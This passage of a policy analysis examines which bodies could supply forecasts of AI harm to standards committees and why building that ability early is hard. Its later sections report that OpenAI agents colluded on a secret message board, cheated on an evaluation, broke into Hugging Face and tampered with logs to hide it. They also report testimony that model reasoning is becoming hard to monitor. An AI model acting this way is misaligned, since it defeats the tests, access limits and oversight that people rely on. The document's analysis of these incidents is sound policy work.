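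The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. LEAP's forecasters put military systems just behind infrastructure failures and cyberattacks as a likely cause of an AI disaster, so a forecast from the panel would leave out part of the risk. The panel's link to standards is also weak, because its reports go to a UN dialogue on AI governance and do not prescribe policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that writes technical standards, could provide a connection through its staff in the panel's secretariat, but the secretariat supports the panel without directing its research.

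Governments have also proposed new bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. Canada has suggested a Technology Stability Board for AI. Either body could be given a forecasting role at the start, which is usually easier than adding one later.

### Independent forecasters

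The official bodies avoid publishing probabilities of AI catastrophes, but the Forecasting Research Institute does so regularly through its LEAP panel and AIRO dashboard. It also scores its earlier forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Its forecasters mostly see only public information, which can make their forecasts less accurate. When participants in the 2022 tournament submitted their last forecasts in October, OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, which it released the following March. Anyone who had tested GPT-4 would have known that the tournament's forecasts of AI performance on the MMLU exam questions were far too low. Access to unreleased models helps most with forecasts about a year ahead, but better knowledge of current performance and its rate of growth would still improve a projection from 2026 to 2032.

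Much of the institute's money has come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and also funds work on AI safety. The institute therefore does not depend on AI developers, but a sceptical committee member could object that its main funder already believes the danger is serious. This objection has some basis, given how the institute recruited the concerned side of its 2023 debate. But the institute has also published the sceptics' estimates, and its scores are easy to check.

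The tournament's forecasts have already been used to make a practical decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report by an economist at Open Philanthropy, assesses whether paying to speed up science would do more harm than good if faster progress also made biological catastrophes more likely. Its calculation directly uses the tournament's estimates of that danger.

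Other organisations have paid for forecasts when they had a direct interest in the answer. American intelligence agencies funded the early forecasting tournaments, and the Global Risk Institute funded its survey on quantum computers. A group of insurers or power companies could commission a similar survey on AI. That would reduce the dependence on one philanthropic funder, and the companies' experts would be more likely to take the results to the committees they sit on.

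### A standards authority run by the companies

AI developers have the best access to their own models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He argued that industry should provide most of the money, since the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

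The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to later reports summarised in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. A news search in early December found no report of a launch.

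The authority's reported tasks do not include forecasting, but the authority could bring together test results from three of the leading developers, which would be very useful for forecasting. It would also write its own standards, so it could revise a draft in response to a forecast without going through any other organisation.

The companies modeled the AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but the law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The AI authority would have no government oversight, and the companies have not explained how it would enforce its standards. If membership is voluntary, a company that dislikes a standard can leave.

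Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have criticised the idea that AI companies can regulate themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the leading American developers, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the largest companies choosing who writes them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the body would have no inside knowledge of Meta's models or of the Chinese models that anyone can download.

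The companies' best argument for a voluntary effort is that there may currently be no alternative. Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers "hoaxes", and OpenAI has promised to build a voluntary effort "now, with or without government support". Such an effort could start collecting data years before any law required it.

Self-interest is a bigger problem for forecasts than for measurements. If the authority published a misleading test score, an outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat the test and expose it. But if the authority gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2032 where an impartial forecaster would give 5%, nobody could prove the forecast wrong for years, if ever. The authority would therefore be more useful supplying data to outside forecasters than making forecasts itself.

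### OpenAI's proposal for international standards

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI separately proposed that the United States lead an international effort on standards for frontier models, including standards for recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI that does more and more of the work of developing its successors. The effort would draw on AI institutes in ten other countries. Standard-setting would run through national industry bodies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Governments would decide whether to put the results into law, since OpenAI does not want the standards themselves to act as licences or require approval before a release.

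*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes standards that could have developers measure how much research their AI does by itself, agree on which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and classify and report incidents on a common severity scale.

The incident scale could help forecasters most, because it would give them base rates. Suppose developers reported 400 minor incidents a year, 80 that were ten times as harmful, and 16 that were a hundred times as harmful. Incidents would then be five times rarer with each tenfold increase in harm. If that pattern continued, forecasters would expect about three incidents a year at the next level and about two every three years at the one after, even if neither kind had yet occurred. Earthquake researchers similarly estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from small ones.

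Uneven reporting could easily distort such an extrapolation. If companies reported nearly all their serious incidents but few of the minor ones, the number of incidents would appear to fall more slowly with severity than it really does, and the forecast for the largest incidents would be too high. The forecast would be too low if companies hid the serious ones. The pattern could also change as AI improves, or fail to hold for the worst disasters if they have different causes from smaller incidents. Still, five years of consistent reports would give forecasters far more evidence than they have now.

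Reporting under OpenAI's plan would be compulsory only where a government required it. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, went further in a report launched in Geneva in July, recommending that developers be required to report serious incidents within about 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. A legal duty would make the counts more complete, though a company might still class an incident as minor to avoid reporting it.

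### Getting a forecast into a draft

A search found no case in which a standard-setting body had commissioned or cited a quantitative forecast of harm from AI. The closest example is the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to make forecasts, but these cover what AI models will be able to do rather than the harm they might cause, and the Code is not strictly a standard. A committee may have discussed a forecast of harm in private, since confidentiality rules cover unfinished drafts.

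Forecasting organisations could contribute under ISO's existing rules, which let outside organisations become "liaisons" of a committee. Liaisons can see drafts, comment on them and propose new projects, but they cannot vote. The Forecasting Research Institute or the UK institute could apply for this status with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Companies can already take part in SC 42's work. OpenAI does, as it explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, so its view of where AI is heading can influence a draft even if it isn't presented as a forecast.

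A forecast might be most useful at the start, when a national member has to show that a new standard is needed. The member could cite LEAP's figures, which imply a roughly one-in-five chance of a serious AI disaster by the end of 2032.

The candidates have different gaps, so a committee would do better to combine them than to choose one. For instance, the UK institute could show some of its unpublished results to forecasters who agreed to keep them secret. The Forecasting Research Institute could then collect, publish and later score the forecasters' probabilities, and a liaison could take those probabilities to the committee.

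| Possible supplier | Access to models and data | Skill | Independence | Publication and scoring | Route to a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Good, but voluntary | Strong on AI; publishes no forecasts | Part of a government; needs companies' cooperation | Publishes trends; nothing to score | Indirect, through best practice |
| EU Scientific Panel | Through the Commission's legal powers | Strong on AI; untested at forecasting | Good | No forecasts so far | Through the AI Office and Advisory Forum |
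| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Broad; reports others' forecasts | Good | Yearly; no scores | No formal route |
| UN scientific panel | No known right of access | Broad; avoids prediction | Good | Yearly, with extra briefs; no scores | Weak, through a UN dialogue |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mostly public information | Strongest on forecasting | Free of developers; relies on one large funder | Frequent, with scores | None yet; could become a liaison |
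| Planned industry authority | Potentially the best | Strong on AI; no forecasting role announced | Weak | Not announced | Direct, since it would write standards |

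## Why is it hard to build this ability before harm appears?

A committee could combine several of these suppliers, but someone would have to fund and staff the arrangement for years before any AI catastrophe happened. Some of the difficulty is common to all new technology, and some comes from how governments spend money, hire people and deal with companies.

### Too early to know, too late to change

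The general problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't yet tell what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so many jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars, whose most serious problem, according to a British royal commission in the 1900s, was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes did to city air, they had built their cities around cars.

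A rule that AI models' reasoning must stay readable would probably have been easier to follow before any model's reasoning became hard to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of deception. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, urged developers to keep that reasoning open to inspection. A senator asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had happened a year earlier, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a mixture that was not entirely English, and Hobbhahn knew of no reliable way to monitor such a system.

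The International AI Safety Report describes a related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on early evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Collingridge's version allows for a middle period in which the harm is visible and change is still practical. With AI, that period may be shorter than the three years ISO gives for developing a standard.

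Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting. Expiry clauses and scheduled revisions follow this advice, but it does not help once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights.

### Money and credit

Public budgets tend to follow past harm. From 2012 to 2021, American budget rules let Congress exceed its spending limits for disaster relief by an amount based on average spending over the previous ten years. This formula works fairly well for floods and hurricanes, but it would allow nothing for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

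Governments can still fund this work, but the sums have been small. The US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST in 2023, had an initial budget of $10 million, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from FAS, a science-policy group in Washington, argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the government's AI plans require.

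Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Voters are less familiar with AI catastrophes than with floods and storms, so they would probably reward politicians even less for preventing one.

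The voters' behaviour is partly reasonable, because success is hard to see. LEAP's forecasts imply about a 19% chance of a serious AI disaster by the end of 2032. If a standard halved that risk, the six years would pass without a disaster 90.5% of the time, compared with 81% if it did nothing. After six years with no disaster and constant complaints from companies about the standard's cost, someone who started out undecided between those two possibilities should be only about 53% confident that it had worked.

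### Staff, secrecy and seats on committees

NIST (2026) ended a March presentation to its outside advisers by asking how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Pay is an obvious obstacle. The main US civil-service scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, so the institute's first $10 million would have paid about 50 people at the top of the scale for a year, with nothing left for computing. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, or about 500 years of top civil-service pay. Few researchers get such offers, but leading companies routinely pay more than the government can. The FAS proposal would partly avoid this problem, because an outside organisation would run the laboratory for the government and would not be bound by the civil-service scale.

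Well-paid staff would still lack much of the evidence, because it is inside the companies, which sometimes miss it themselves. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's models set up a secret message board in the spring to swap ideas for cheating on a test, and that staff didn't notice for weeks. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. A forecaster who counts published incidents is therefore measuring companies' openness as well as AI's behaviour. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since an account of exactly how an agent escaped could help an attacker, but those reasons are much weaker for the number and severity of incidents.

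Companies with a stake in the outcome also fill many of the committee seats. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the European Ombudsman, found that 55% of the 143 members of Europe's AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. The Commission later published figures that put companies in the minority, based on the experts' own descriptions of themselves. A committee can't simply exclude the companies, because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models.

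A company can honestly vote against a precaution that would benefit society. The invented $30 billion precaution against a $5 trillion catastrophe is worth its cost to society if the catastrophe's probability exceeds 1.2%. But if one company worth $500 billion had to pay the whole cost, its shareholders could lose at most the company's value, a tenth of the total damage. For them, the precaution would be worth its cost only if the probability exceeded 12%. Between 1.2% and 12%, the company and the public have opposite interests even if they agree on the forecast.

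### The US institute and its three names

The history of the US AI Safety Institute shows how quickly a government can change the purpose of a body that might have built up this ability. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, at an international summit in Britain. In October 2024, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, listed its goals in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), including advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems. The institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. A presidential memorandum gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release and give developers detailed guidance on managing risks, and 270 days to submit its first annual report to the White House. The annual report could have become a regular place for an official forecast.

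The Republican Party's 2024 platform, quoted in The National (2026), had already promised to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It called the order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation, and promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The administration seems to have first considered a milder change to the institute. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release kept "safety" in the name and left the duties largely unchanged.

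In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation for too long, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre would still evaluate models and develop good practice, so the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the news calmly. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the group's view that the "core mission" would continue.

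| From | Name | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |

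NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the centre's present name and lists its duties. The centre helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers to test their models, and assesses foreign AI. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In 2024, its international task was to build a global network for AI safety.

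The centre is to concentrate its national security testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is the best part of the administration's case, because a small body with little money may achieve more on dangers it can test than on ones it can only argue about, and a test result is harder to dismiss as political. The wording still allows the centre to prepare for something that has never happened, since a laboratory can demonstrate a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. But it gives the centre little reason to study gradual loss of control or the interaction of many companies' systems, which are hard to demonstrate in advance.

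In a May 2026 Federal Register notice, NIST also renamed the institute's consortium, which brings together more than 290 organisations, from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the new focus as measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American technology. NIST said that some earlier work would continue. One of the six new task groups is working on a zero draft about testing AI, so the consortium may now be able to contribute to standards more directly than before.

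Worry about slowing American companies has also affected policy on frontier models. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order on government review of the most advanced systems because he thought it could weaken the country's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026). The draft asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would delay products, and the version Trump signed in June asked for 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Both versions were voluntary.

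The latest name change followed an executive order of 29 September that required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports the White House's reasoning that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the older term, and that the new term better captures the systems' promise. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence.

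The order makes "superintelligence" ambiguous for anyone writing standards. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which would include a spam filter. An American proposal for an international standard on "SI risks" could therefore cover either nearly all software that makes predictions or machines that don't exist yet.

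The centre still did some forward-looking work through all this. By March 2026 it had published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and had asked the public how to anticipate risks from agents still in development. On 14 May NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, which covers gaps in preparedness. In July, between the workshop and the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after cheating on an evaluation. NIST had picked the right subject, but developers did not yet have to follow its work.

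Continuity may matter as much as the name. A programme that forecasts harm up to the end of 2032 will run through two presidential elections, in 2028 and 2032. NIST's work on quantum-safe cryptography survived several changes of president, perhaps because neither party saw it as the other's project.

### Relying less on foresight

If foresight is hard to fund and protect, it might be better to rely on it less. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the technology can do. They want a wide range of defences and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. They also value institutions as a source of stability and want them seriously reformed. In 2025,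 Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

A good example of resilience came from the Senate hearing, where Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The utility didn't need a forecast of AI's abilities to take this precaution, which also works against human attackers.

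General defences of this kind are the better choice when no single danger makes up a large share of the total risk. Suppose a committee can adopt only one of two measures, a safeguard that removes 80% of one particular danger or a general measure that removes 20% of every danger. If the particular danger makes up a share s of the total risk, the safeguard removes 0.8s of the total and the general measure removes 0.2. The safeguard is better only if s is more than 25%. A committee that sees five equally likely dangers should therefore choose the general measure, while one with good evidence that a single danger makes up half the risk should choose the safeguard. For this choice, forecasts are useful only for ranking the dangers, not for predicting when any of them will arrive.

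Resilience also suits the way standards bodies already work. Committees for electricity, water and banking have members, budgets and customers, and they can tighten rules on backups or passwords without first agreeing about superintelligence.

But resilience has some of the same problems as foresight. Gaudette told senators that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks adequately, so prevention is underfunded there too, even though cyberattacks are common. Kapoor and colleagues' own argument is also a reason not to rely too heavily on resilience. If organisations adapt slowly, they will also build defences slowly, while a criminal can start using a new AI tool without having to reform an organisation. Resilience also can't help a society recover from a permanent loss. Kapoor and colleagues don't propose abandoning foresight. They have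 founded a research organisation, STABL, and want evidence on how fast AI is spreading and whether it will come to improve itself.

### Do warning events prompt action in time?

Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to push governments into acting before a catastrophe. The nuclear industry offers evidence for and against this. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Someone found the fault in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be far worse at full power and that operators needed clearer instructions. Those instructions had not gone out by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a plant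 of the same basic design. Operators again cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

By December 1979, nine months after the accident, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets performance standards for plants and inspects them. Everyone knew about the accident, but few people had known about the earlier near miss, and it had changed almost nothing in 18 months. Luckily, the reactor's containment building held in most of the radioactive material, but an industry that acts only after a visible accident is relying on the first one being survivable.

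The AI incidents of 2026 were public but did limited damage. Hobbhahn called them "our warning shots". Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

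The political response came quickly. By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late September a legal group sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The White House held a summit with technology executives, who signed an accord of their own (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force.

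The most useful publication for standards, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), appeared on 16 October, about three months after the Hugging Face breach. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Companies should limit what agents can reach, expect them to find and exploit security flaws, prepare ways to shut them down quickly, and notify the government of incidents. It also defines a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't. Davis-Besse was a near-miss at a nuclear plant, and sharing reports of such events might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident.

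Three months is a third of the time ISO's shortest route takes, so the incidents did speed up the work. But the practices are voluntary and deal mainly with the kind of event that had just happened, and the agencies left a common scale for incident severity to future work. An agency preparing for the next threat would have to consider other kinds of events, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

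Binding rules have proved harder. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the Senate hearing, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged Congress to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability applies even if a company has taken reasonable care, so legislators could pass such a law without predicting which precautions will be needed. However, the law could not make a company pay more than it is worth. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called for an inquiry into systemic failures, leading to meaningful regulation.

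A warning event can convince people that a danger is real without settling what to do if a rival does nothing. Senators who agreed about the danger still disagreed about slowing down. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government would let rogue agents loose in its own economy when it restricts the internet so severely.

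A larger disaster might overcome that disagreement, but it would probably come too late for a rule in 2032. LEAP's forecasts imply a 19% chance of a serious AI disaster by then, or about 3.5% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If governments act only after such a disaster and their response takes five years, roughly as long as the AI Act's delayed rules, the disaster would have to happen by the end of 2027 for a rule to be in force by the end of 2032. The chance of that is about 3.5%. If a finished draft cut the response to nine months, the disaster could happen as late as March 2032, and the chance would rise to about 17%. Both figures may be too low if the world is heading towards catastrophe, because smaller disasters would then probably be more common. Incidents like those of summer 2026 are likely to be even more frequent than such disasters, and a committee could use them as triggers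 without waiting for anyone to die.
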